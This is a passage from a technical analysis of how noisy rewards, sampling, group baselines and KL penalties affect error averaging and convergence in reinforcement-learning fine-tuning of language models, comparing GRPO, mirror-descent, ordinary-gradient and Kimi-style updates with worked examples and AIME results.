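Given the earlier steps, the estimate for $y$ has expected value $\pi_k(y)\cdot r(y)/\pi_k(y)=r(y)$. This holds for any $\pi_k$, however badly earlier errors have distorted it. The error therefore has mean zero given those steps, so adaptive sampling alone does not break the averaging condition.

The variance is another matter. If the reward noise has variance $\sigma^2$,

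$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat r_k(y)\big]=\frac{r(y)^2+\sigma^2}{\pi_k(y)}-r(y)^2$$

With a noise-free reward of 1, the estimate's variance is 1 when $\pi_k(y) = 0.5$ and 99 when $\pi_k(y) = 0.01$. By comparison, the noise in a score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. Drawing a group of $G$ responses divides the estimate's variance by $G$ but doesn't change how it depends on $\pi_k(y)$.

The law of large numbers requires the size of the errors to stay under control, and here that size depends on the policy. For a reward of 1, the average error over $k$ updates has variance $\frac1{k^2}\sum_j(1/\pi_j(y)-1)$. If the response's probability $\pi_j(y)$ stays at 0.01, this equals $99/k$, and after 9,900 updates the average error is typically 0.1. If the probability falls like $1/j$, the variance approaches 1/2 instead of zero. If it falls exponentially, most runs stop drawing the response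 altogether. The mean across runs is still correct, but only because a few runs with enormous estimates offset the errors in the rest.

### How a run settles on a worse response

Suppose there are two responses with noise-free rewards, 1 for $a$ and 0.7 for $b$. The policy starts with equal odds, $\lambda=1$, and there is no baseline. If the first draw is $b$, the mirror-descent step raises its log-odds by $0.7/0.5=1.4$ and its probability to 0.80. A second draw of $b$ raises it to 0.91 and a third to 0.95. Each draw of $b$ makes the next one more likely, even though the rewards are exact. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives a 33 percent chance that the policy never draws $a$.

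Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this *committal* behaviour. They tested rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, which makes both responses look good. In 100 runs of 200 updates each, the share that settled on the worse response rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent as the step size increased. Smaller steps lower the risk without removing it. With $\lambda=10$ in the example above, the chance of never drawing $a$ falls to about 1 in 5,000.

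To test whether high variance, the usual explanation, accounts for such failures, Chung and colleagues compared baselines that give the gradient estimate the same variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so it is equal at 1/2 above and 1/2 below the baseline that minimises it. They used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 percent. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower baseline, and some with the minimum-variance baseline, settled on the second best. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, and drawing the second-best action then makes that action more likely. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 favours the best action whichever action the policy draws, and they prove that such a baseline leads to the best policy with probability 1, despite its larger variance.

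A similar pattern appeared in a small maze with several goals, where actions have later consequences. Low baselines made the policy less varied early on, and with the lowest one the policy got stuck without reaching any goal. With high baselines, the policy earned more reward but didn't fully converge.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to any number of actions. It studies the *natural policy gradient*, which is the same as the mirror-descent step for a policy with one adjustable weight per action. If rewards are positive and noise-free, the step size is constant, there is no baseline, and actions are drawn from the current policy, then for every action, including the worst, there is a positive probability that the policy converges to always choosing it. This still holds when each update uses a batch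 of several draws, as long as the batch size is fixed.

The proof depends on how fast $\pi_k(b)$ approaches 1 when the policy keeps drawing the same action $b$. The chance of drawing $b$ forever is the product of the probabilities $\pi_k(b)$, which is positive only if $\sum_k(1-\pi_k(b))$ is finite. If $1-\pi_k(b)$ shrinks like $1/k$, the sum is infinite and the policy eventually draws another action. If it shrinks exponentially, as in the example, the sum is finite. The average error stops vanishing at the same $1/k$ threshold.

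Mei and colleagues also suggest that this explains why some reinforcement-learning methods give very different results with different random seeds. Doing several independent runs quickly reduces the risk that every run fails. If each run fails with probability 0.33, the probability that five runs all fail is 0.004.

### The ordinary gradient commits more slowly

The basic policy-gradient update does not divide by the probability. With one weight $\theta(y)$ per response and $\pi\propto e^\theta$, drawing $y$ with reward $\tilde r$ changes the weights by

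$$\theta(y)\leftarrow\theta(y)+\eta\,(1-\pi(y))\,\tilde r,\qquad \theta(y')\leftarrow\theta(y')-\eta\,\pi(y')\,\tilde r\quad\text{for }y'\ne y$$

As $\pi(y)$ approaches 1, both changes approach zero. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.7, the chance that the policy has drawn only $b$ so far develops as follows, with $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=1$:

| Updates | Sampled mirror-descent step | Ordinary gradient |
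|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 11% |
| 100 | 33% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.4% |

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong et al., 2023) proves that the ordinary gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, even with noisy rewards, if the step size is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant step size. Both proofs assume that no two actions have the same average reward.

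The mirror-descent step gives each update the same weight in the final policy, which is why errors average out when every response gets a score. To keep that equal weighting with sampled responses, the step has to divide by $\pi(y)$, which makes the policy prone to commit to a response too early. The ordinary gradient avoids the division, but on average it moves $\theta(y)$ by $\eta\,\pi(y)\,(r(y)-v)$, where $v$ is the policy's average reward. Errors made while a response is common therefore count for more than errors made while it is rare. These weights also differ from response to response, so the effect is not equivalent to changing $\lambda$ from one update to the next.

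It also makes learning slow when the best response starts out rare. Mei and colleagues construct a case in which at least 90 percent of the gap between the best and second-best actions remains for a number of updates inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. In simulations with ten actions, where the best one started with a probability of 2 or 3 percent, performance stayed flat for a long time before the policy found it.

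The 2021 paper by Mei and colleagues shows that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable for a broad class of updates, those that commit to some worse action as readily as to the best one. Such an update can't both reach the best policy with certainty and converge faster than $1/k$. This conflict disappears when the exact reward of every action is known, and the mirror-descent step then converges exponentially fast.

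In all these proofs, each action has its own weight. In a language model, updates on similar responses can also raise the probability of a response that has become rare, so a policy may recover sooner than the theory suggests. These updates help less when an entire solution method has become rare, and the "response" in these examples is best read as such a recurring method.

### What a group baseline changes

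A baseline equal to $v$ makes the mirror-descent step smaller when one response has nearly all the probability. In that case, $v$ is close to that response's reward, so its advantage is close to zero and drawing it again barely changes the policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline and noise-free rewards, no update lowers the expected reward. The variance of the estimates remains unbounded, so reduced variance cannot explain this result.

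Noisy rewards bring part of the problem back, because a good response with an unlucky score gets a negative advantage. For this case, the convergence proof uses a step size proportional to $\pi(y)\,|r(y)-v|$. The factor $\pi(y)$ cancels the division by $\pi(y)$, so the update again loses its equal weighting. This step size also requires the true rewards, which nobody has in practice.

Even then, recovery from a bad start can take a very long time. In one simulation, the best of 20 actions had an average reward of 0.97, but the policy initially chose the second best, with an average of 0.95, 88 percent of the time. Each sampled reward was 3 above or below the action's average. The policy needed about 8 million updates to recover.

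*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* leaves open what happens when the baseline is an estimate, as it is in RLOO and GRPO. Part of the answer follows from the fact that the advantages in a group add up to zero, whether the baseline is the group mean or leave-one-out, with or without normalization. A group of identical responses therefore leaves the policy unchanged, even if the scores are noisy, so a run of identical draws can't trap the policy as it did in the first example.

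Mixed groups can still do damage. Suppose a judge accepts $a$ 60 percent of the time and $b$ 40 percent of the time, and the policy currently produces $a$ with probability 0.01. A group of eight contains one $a$ and seven $b$, and the leave-one-out baseline for $a$ is at its average of 0.4. With importance weighting, the log-odds of $a$ change by its advantage divided by $8\lambda\cdot0.01\cdot0.99$:

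| Verdict on $a$ | Advantage of $a$ | New probability, $\lambda=1$ | New probability, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (60%) | +0.6 | 0.95 | 0.021 |
| Rejected (40%) | −0.4 | 0.000065 | 0.006 |

Before the update, $a$ appeared in one group out of 13 on average. After a rejection with $\lambda=1$, it appears in about one group out of 1,900, so a training run of a few hundred updates would probably never correct the mistake. With $\lambda=10$, it appears in about one group out of 21. An ordinary gradient step with $\eta=1$ would only lower the probability of $a$ from 1 to 0.9 percent.

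Group-based methods compare each response only with the others in its group. If the best response is not sampled, the second best can get a positive advantage and become even more likely relative to the best. Importance weighting makes up for this on average by giving the best response large gains when it is sampled. The ordinary gradient does so only if the best response is sampled often enough.

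With a group baseline, the advantages add up to zero, so the terms in the ordinary gradient for responses outside the group cancel. Each update then changes $\theta(y)$ by $\eta/G$ times the sum of the advantages of the copies of $y$ in the group. Errors on $y$ therefore average out over the number of times the policy draws it instead of over the number of updates. With groups of eight, a response with probability 0.01 takes 1,250 updates to be drawn 100 times, while one with probability 0.5 takes 25 updates.

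### Equally good responses drift apart

Suppose now that two responses have exactly the same true reward, and go back to scoring both at every update. The log-odds between them change only through noise. Each update adds $(\xi_k(a)-\xi_k(b))/\lambda$, which is as likely to favour one as the other, so the log-odds perform a random walk. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two start out equally likely, the standard deviation of the log-odds after $k$ updates is

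$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2k}}{\lambda}$$

For $\sigma=0.5$, the value for a judge that accepts half the time, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.7 after 100 updates with $\lambda=10$. Log-odds of 0.7 split the probability 67 to 33 percent between the two responses. With $\lambda=1$, the standard deviation is 7, and log-odds of 7 leave the less likely response with 0.1 percent. In about half of runs with $\lambda=1$, one response therefore has more than 99 percent of the probability after 100 updates, and chance alone determines which one.

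The errors average out here, as the theorem predicts. After 100 updates, the average error on each response is typically only 0.05. But the exponent in the policy multiplies this average by $k/\lambda$, which is 100 for $\lambda=1$, so even a small difference in average error can make one response much more likely than another. Expected reward doesn't fall, because the responses are equally good, but the policy loses diversity, which a bound on reward doesn't measure.

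A larger $\lambda$ preserves more diversity even if training runs proportionally longer, since the noise grows more slowly than the signal.

Sampling adds to the drift. A group with identical rewards changes nothing, but when a group contains both correct and wrong responses, the correct ones gain probability relative to equally correct ones that the policy did not sample. Noisy verdicts can shift probabilities even when all the responses in a group are equally good, and importance weighting can make these shifts very large. Suppose a policy gives each of 1,000 equally good responses a probability of 0.001, and a judge accepts four of the eight different responses in a group. With the group-mean baseline and $\lambda=10$, a single update raises the combined probability of those four from 0.4 to 68 percent. The size of the step therefore depends on how rare the responses are as well as on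 $\lambda$.

The ordinary gradient avoids such jumps, but even without noise it can widen the gap between the probabilities of equally good responses. Mei and colleagues point out that if two responses have the same above-average reward, the likelier one gains more, because its expected step is proportional to its probability. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.5. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the first response's share of the correct answers grows from 60 percent to about 83 percent by the time the wrong response falls to 1 percent. Exact mirror-descent steps would keep that share at 60 percent.

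Mei and colleagues argue that one of the tied responses eventually gets nearly all the probability, but they show this only for expected updates. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the ordinary gradient still reaches the highest reward when responses tie.

Chen and colleagues calculate how a single importance-weighted update changes the policy's *entropy*, a measure of its diversity, when the rewards are coin flips. With only two possible responses, entropy falls on average if the likelier one has less than 82.4 percent of the probability, and rises if it has more. The update is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds, but when the policy is very lopsided, a step towards equal probabilities raises entropy more than a step away lowers it. To leading order, the average change is proportional to the square of the step size and, except in very small groups, inversely proportional to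 $G$, the number of responses per group.

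## KL penalties to the previous policy and to a fixed reference

With only a proximal penalty, the random drift between equally good responses can grow without limit. In the earlier example with $\lambda=10$, the standard deviation of their log-odds grows from 0.7 after 100 updates to 7 after 10,000. A reference KL penalty limits the drift by pulling the policy back towards a fixed starting point. It also gradually reduces the influence of old scores on the policy, so their errors eventually stop offsetting new ones.

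### Solving the update with both penalties

With both penalties, the next policy for a prompt maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r_k(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\tilde r_k$ is the observed reward at update $k$. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\lambda+\beta}}\;\pi_k(y)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}}\;\exp\Big(\frac{\tilde r_k(y)}{\lambda+\beta}\Big)$$

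The first two factors are a weighted geometric mean of the reference and the previous policy. Write $a=\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$ for the weight of the previous policy. If training starts at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, substituting the formula into itself gives

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\,(1-a)\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}a^{\,k-1-j}\,\tilde r_j(y)\Big)$$

Past rewards now enter as an exponential moving average, with weight $1-a$ on the latest reward, $a(1-a)$ on the one before it, and so on. Without errors, the policy converges to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ after normalization, for any $\lambda$.

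If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their moving average approaches

$$\sigma^2(1-a)^2\big(1+a^2+a^4+\cdots\big)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-a}{1+a}$$

For $a=0.9$ this is about $0.05\,\sigma^2$, the same as for a plain average over 19 updates. More training doesn't reduce it further.

The earlier judge accepts response $a$ 60 percent of the time and response $b$ 40 percent of the time. If $\beta=0.2$ and the reference policy produces both equally often, the error-free solution has log-odds of $(0.6-0.4)/0.2=1$ for $a$ over $b$, so it produces $a$ with probability 0.73.

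| Decay | $\lambda$ | Log-odds (mean ± one standard deviation) | Probability of response $a$ over that range | Updates to get 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 ± 2.0 | 0.27 to 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.55 to 0.86 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 0.68 to 0.78 | 230 |

In the same formula, the reference penalty limits the drift between equally good responses. Adding it with $\beta=0.04$ to the example with $\lambda=10$ keeps the standard deviation of the log-odds below 0.8, however long training lasts.

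Vieillard and colleagues cover this case in a second theorem. They add an entropy penalty with coefficient $\tau$, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. Up to a constant, this is a reference KL penalty with a uniform reference, so $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$ and $a=\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$. The error part of the bound becomes

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big((1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\,\|E_j\|_\infty\Big),\qquad E_j=(1-a)\sum_{i=1}^{j}a^{\,j-i}\epsilon_i$$

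This bound has the same form as the standard one, including the squared horizon, but replaces each single error with a moving average $E_j$. Errors can cancel within each $E_j$, but the sizes of the different $E_j$ still add up. The bound measures distance to the best policy for the penalized objective, which is generally not the policy with the highest reward.

A decay closer to 1 averages over more errors but slows the start of training. Vieillard and colleagues saw this trade-off in their small random decision problems. In the neural-network experiments, medium to large decay values usually gave better results for a given entropy penalty.

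Full averaging is still possible with a fixed reference if the proximal penalty grows during training. Setting $\lambda_k=k\beta$ gives update $k$ a decay of $k/(k+1)$, which makes the moving average a plain average of all rewards so far.

### A reference penalty alone

Training on human preferences usually penalizes only the distance from the reference, as InstructGPT's did. Setting $\lambda=0$ in the solution gives

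$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r_k(y)/\beta}$$

The new policy no longer depends on the previous policy, only on the latest rewards. In the example with the judge, the log-odds would jump between −5, 0 and 5 from one update to the next, and the probability of response $a$ between 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. Vieillard and colleagues accordingly find that an entropy penalty alone gives no advantage in error propagation. For $\lambda=0$, their second theorem reduces to the standard dependence on the sizes of individual errors.

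Ordinary training on human preferences would have no error averaging if the trainer solved each penalized problem completely before collecting new scores. In practice, trainers take one or a few small gradient steps from the current policy and then sample again, so each update keeps most of the old policy.

### The learning rate as a proximal penalty

The *natural gradient* makes the comparison exact. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy's probabilities change when the parameters change. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) describes it as the direction of steepest ascent when the KL divergence from the current policy limits the step. For a policy with one weight per response, a natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ on the reward is a mirror-descent step with $\lambda=1/\eta$.

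If the objective also contains a reference penalty, the same step gives

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\;\pi_k(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;e^{\eta\,\tilde r_k(y)}$$

which is the two-penalty solution with $\lambda+\beta=1/\eta$ and a decay of $1-\eta\beta$. The trainer has added no proximal penalty, but the small step has the same effect as one. With $\beta=0.04$ and $\eta=0.1$, the decay is 0.996, and only 0.2 percent of the noise variance remains.

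Repeated steps on the same scores shorten this memory. After $n$ natural-gradient steps on one batch, the decay factor per batch is $(1-\eta\beta)^n$. With 16 steps in the same example, this factor falls to 0.94, and 3.2 percent of the noise variance remains. As $n$ grows, the factor goes to zero and the result approaches the exact solution, which keeps only the latest error.

Language-model training uses ordinary gradients, usually rescaled by an optimizer such as Adam, so the $\eta$ in these formulas is not the learning rate in a configuration file. The basic mechanism is still the same, and it does not require a KL penalty. Each update adds a small step to the parameters, so an error in one direction offsets an earlier error in the opposite direction, as long as the policy has not changed much in between.

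An explicit proximal penalty does nothing if the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$ has its minimum at $\pi=\pi_k$, so its gradient there is zero. Zhang and Ba give the local approximation

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta'})\approx F(\theta-\theta')$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. For the first step on a new batch, $\theta$ equals $\theta'$, and the coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies zero.

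The penalty has no effect until the second gradient step. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, have rewards of 1 and 0, and training takes gradient steps of size 0.2 on their log-odds. After one step, the log-odds are 0.05 with or without a penalty of $\lambda=10$. After four steps, they are 0.20 without the penalty and 0.094 with it, close to the exact solution of $1/\lambda=0.1$. A proximal penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the learning rate determines how many batches the policy averages over.

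### Resetting or moving the reference

A trainer can also restore long-run averaging by moving the reference. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL, a method for long training runs, periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. In the exact theory, each period between resets multiplies the policy by $e^{M/\beta}$, where $M$ is the moving average of the rewards at the end of that period, and these factors accumulate. Resetting the reference after every update turns the reference penalty into a proximal one.

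With resets every 100 updates and no other penalty, the policy would retain ten sets of scores after 1,000 exact updates, one from the end of each 100-update period. With a decay of 0.9, each period contributes a moving average equivalent to 19 updates, so the policy retains the equivalent of about 190 updates' scores.

Resets also remove the limit on persistent errors. Suppose a judge gives confident wording an undeserved bonus of 0.05. With a fixed reference and $\beta=0.04$, the bonus can add at most $0.05/0.04=1.25$ to the log-odds, which makes confident responses 3.5 times as likely relative to others. With resets, it adds 12.5 after ten periods, a factor of more than 250,000. The effect of true reward differences on the log-odds also grows tenfold, so resets help when the scorer is accurate on average and do harm when it isn't.

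Zhang and Ba move the reference a little after each update. Its parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters with decay $\kappa$:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\kappa\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\kappa)\,\theta$$

The *lag* is the difference $\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Along a direction in which the Fisher matrix has eigenvalue $f$, each update multiplies the old lag by $\kappa-\eta\beta f$ and adds the new gradient step. The lag stays bounded if $\eta\beta f<1+\kappa$ for the largest eigenvalue, and it doesn't oscillate if $\eta\beta f\le\kappa$.

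The same equations show what happens to an error. An erroneous step moves the policy away from the reference, the penalty pulls the policy back, and meanwhile the reference moves part of the way to meet it. Adding up these movements shows that the fraction of the error that remains for good is

$$\frac{1-\kappa}{1-\kappa+\eta\beta f}$$

When $\kappa=0.99$ and $\eta\beta f=0.04$, a fifth of each error remains, and the policy's steady progress along the true gradient also slows to a fifth. All old errors so end up with equal weight, as they do under a proximal penalty. With a fixed reference ($\kappa=1$), the fraction is zero, so every error eventually fades.

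Combined with GRPO, this method raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the math benchmark OlympiadBench from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7 to 45.8 percent on HotpotQA and from 12.8 to 34.7 percent on Bamboogle. These runs also used a new KL estimator, so the gains can't be attributed to the moving reference alone. A moving reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, which could help even if the training scores had no errors.

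### Penalties with the wrong gradient

All of this assumes that the code applies the KL penalty it is supposed to apply. Summing over all responses is impossible, so trainers estimate the divergence from samples, and three estimators are common. For a response $y$ sampled from the current policy, let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Then

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

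Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the KL divergence on average. But an estimator with the right average doesn't necessarily have the right gradient, and training uses only the gradient. The result also depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number ("in reward") or differentiates through it as a separate term ("as loss"). Liu and colleagues compare the options by the coefficient with which each multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y)$:

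| Estimator and use | Coefficient | Response 10 times as likely as under the reference | Response a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | $-\log u$ | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| $k_2$ as loss | $-\log u$ | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| $k_3$ as loss (GRPO) | $1-u$ | 0.90 | −9.00 |
| $k_1$ as loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two have the correct expected gradient. When $k_1$ is used as a loss, its gradient doesn't depend on the reference policy and is zero in expectation, for the same reason that a constant baseline adds no bias. The penalty therefore only adds noise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds that $k_3$ gives a biased gradient whether it is used in the reward or as a loss.

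GRPO uses $k_3$ as a loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, instead of the intended reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Close to the reference, the two penalties agree, so old errors fade at nearly the same rate. Further away, the pull on responses that have become much likelier levels off at 1, so an error that made such a response likelier fades more slowly than the moving-average formula predicts. Responses that have become rare get a much stronger push back up, but only when the policy samples them.

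Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with $\beta=0.5$ and found that using $k_1$ as the loss gave nearly the same results as using no penalty. With $k_2$ as the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with $k_3$, and its rewards varied less. They also note that implementations with a separate KL term usually omit the correction for samples from an older policy, which biases the penalty whenever a trainer reuses data.

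The formulas for exact updates also apply to the divergence between whole responses, but GRPO applies its penalty to one token at a time. Zhang and Ba show that the whole-response penalty penalizes each token for its own divergence and that of all later tokens, while the token-level penalty penalizes it only for its own. They prefer the token-level version for long reasoning, but the two-penalty solution for whole responses does not apply to it.

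### The Kimi-style update

The training method for Kimi K1.5 and K2 tries to carry out the proximal update itself, with many gradient steps per batch. Xu and colleagues start from the exact mirror-descent step, written as a target for the change in log-probability:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y)}{\pi_k(y)}=\frac{r(y)}{\lambda}-\log Z,\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_k}\big[e^{r(y')/\lambda}\big]$$

A trainer could fit this target by least squares on the sampled responses, but first has to estimate $\log Z$ from the same few samples. The Kimi-style update replaces $\log Z$ with $\bar r/\lambda$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, and minimizes

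$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\frac12\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}-\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\lambda}\Big)^2\right]$$

Multiplying out the square and scaling by $\lambda$ leaves two terms that matter: the ordinary policy-gradient term with a mean baseline, and $k_2$ used as a loss with the previous policy as the reference. The $k_2$ term has zero gradient at $\pi_k$, so the first step on each batch is a plain policy-gradient step.

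The average reward is an accurate replacement for large $\lambda$. For small $\lambda$ it is inaccurate but much less sensitive to sampling. Suppose the pass rate is 1 percent and $\lambda=0.05$, so the true $\log Z$ is 15.4. If one of 16 responses is correct, the leave-one-out estimate of $\log Z$ for each wrong response uses one correct response out of 15 and equals 17.3. The target for each wrong response is then to become about 30 million times less likely. If none of the 16 is correct, the estimate is 0 and the fit changes nothing. With the average reward instead, the target for a wrong response when one of the 16 is correct is $-1.33$, which would lower its probability to about a quarter.

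Xu and colleagues also work out what the Kimi-style update converges to with unlimited samples. It is the exact solution of a problem with an additional penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)-\frac{\nu}{2\lambda}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}-1\Big)^2\right]$$

The requirement that the probabilities sum to one determines $\nu$. For rewards of 0 and 1 and pass rate $p$, the coefficient $\nu/(2\lambda)$ approaches $p(1-p)/2$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so some restraint remains even when the nominal KL penalty is negligible.

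The $\chi^2$ divergence is especially large when something rare becomes common. Moving from a pass rate of 50 percent to 100 percent gives a KL divergence of 0.69 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1. Moving from 1 percent to 100 percent gives 4.6 and 99. With $\lambda=0.05$ and an initial pass rate of 1 percent, an exact mirror-descent step would therefore raise the pass rate to almost 100 percent, while the Kimi-style solution would raise it to about 38 percent. With $\lambda=1$ and an initial pass rate of 50 percent, the resulting pass rates are similar, at 73 and 71 percent.

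This caution weakens the cancellation of errors. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and the scorer gives them 1 and 0 at the first update, then 0 and 1 at the second. Exact mirror-descent steps return the policy to even odds for any $\lambda$, as the averaging theorem implies. With $\lambda=1$, solving the Kimi-style problem twice gives probabilities of 50.2 and 49.8 percent. With $\lambda=0.05$, it gives 98 percent to the response that scored well first and 2 percent to the other. The other response has become rare by the second update and the $\chi^2$ penalty limits its recovery, so the result depends on the order of the errors as well as their sum.

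The example assumes that each update is solved completely and that both responses are scored. A real run takes a limited number of small steps per batch, so the policy moves less and more of the cancellation remains.

### Results on AIME

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaging over 32 answers per problem. Each batch contained 512 prompts with 16 responses per prompt. They split each batch into 16 gradient steps, so by the last step the data came from a policy 15 steps old. GRPO and GSPO, a variant that clips whole-response ratios, used the same schedule without a reference penalty. The on-policy runs collected new responses for every step, used leave-one-out advantages and had no KL penalty.

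| Model and method | $\lambda$ | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | – | 17.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 7B, GSPO | – | 15.5 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 7B, on-policy | – | 18.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| 7B, Kimi-style | 0.005 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| 7B, Kimi-style | 0.01 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| 7B, Kimi-style | 0.02 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| 30B, GRPO | – | 36.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| 30B, GSPO | – | 53.3 | 34.6 | 44.0 |
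| 30B, Kimi-style | 0.01 | 50.0 | 35.1 | 42.6 |
| 30B, Kimi-style | 0.1 | 50.8 | 37.2 | 44.0 |

The Kimi-style update clearly beat GRPO on both models, but this doesn't show that a proximal KL penalty averages errors better. On the 7B model, on-policy training without any penalty scored within 1.1 points of the best Kimi-style runs and above the Kimi-style run with $\lambda=0.01$. The three Kimi-style runs differ by 2 points with no consistent trend in $\lambda$, so the 1.1-point gap could be chance. The similar scores with and without the penalty fit the view that the learning rate does the averaging when every step uses new data. On the 30B model, GSPO did as well as the Kimi-style update.

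The Kimi-style runs were about 4.5 times as fast as on-policy training, taking 0.0126 milliseconds per token overall compared with 0.0569, because large batches make generation more efficient. The update can reuse older data without the losses seen with GRPO on the 7B model.

Xu and colleagues also trained with the exact target, estimating $\log Z$ from the group. This target's ideal solution has perfect cancellation, but training was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger $\lambda$. An error in $\log Z$ shifts all sampled responses relative to the unsampled ones, and this error is huge at low pass rates. The analysis suggests that the exact target needs a group of at least about $1/p$ responses, where $p$ is the pass rate, or about 100 for a pass rate of 1 percent.

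Their convergence guarantee doesn't establish cancellation either. If $J$ is the expected reward, with a maximum of 1, each update satisfies a bound of the form

$$1-J(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;(1-g_k)\big(1-J(\pi_k)\big)+e_k$$

where $g_k$ is the rate of improvement with an ideal update. The term $e_k$ combines the sizes of the errors from limited samples, incomplete optimization and a misestimated target, and it is never negative. Chaining these bounds adds up the sizes. With $g_k=0.1$ and $e_k=0.01$ throughout, the guarantee levels off at a loss of 0.1, even if the errors alternate in sign and would in fact cancel. The result explains why the Kimi-style update tolerates small groups, since its $e_k$ is smaller there, but robustness to each error is a different property from averaging over many.

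### Pooling the scores instead

A separate line of theory shows strong benefits from a fixed reference penalty, which seems to conflict with the finding that an exact update with $\lambda=0$ keeps only the latest error. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies how many scored responses a learner needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best value of the penalized objective. Without a penalty, the number grows like $1/\epsilon^2$. The paper proves that with a reference penalty and a small enough $\epsilon$, the number grows like $1/(\beta\epsilon)$, and that no algorithm can do better in general. For $\beta=0.04$ and $\epsilon=0.002$, $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ is 20 times smaller than $1/\epsilon^2$.

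The difference is that the learner of Zhao and colleagues fits a reward function $\hat r$ to the scores it has collected, then computes the exact policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Fresh errors average out in $\hat r$ before they reach the policy, so the policy doesn't have to retain information from earlier data.

The faster rate comes from the shape of the penalized objective. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses the fact that the loss of any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the penalized optimum $\pi^*$. If the fitted reward has a small error $f(y)$, then

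$$\text{loss}=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[f(y)\big]$$

The loss is quadratic in the error, and averaging $n$ scores divides the expected squared error by $n$. In the example with the judge and $\beta=0.2$, the expected loss is about $0.24/n$, or 0.0024 after 100 scorings of each response. With online updates and a decay of 0.9, the expected loss stays at about 0.012, because the moving average never reduces the error more than averaging 19 scores would.

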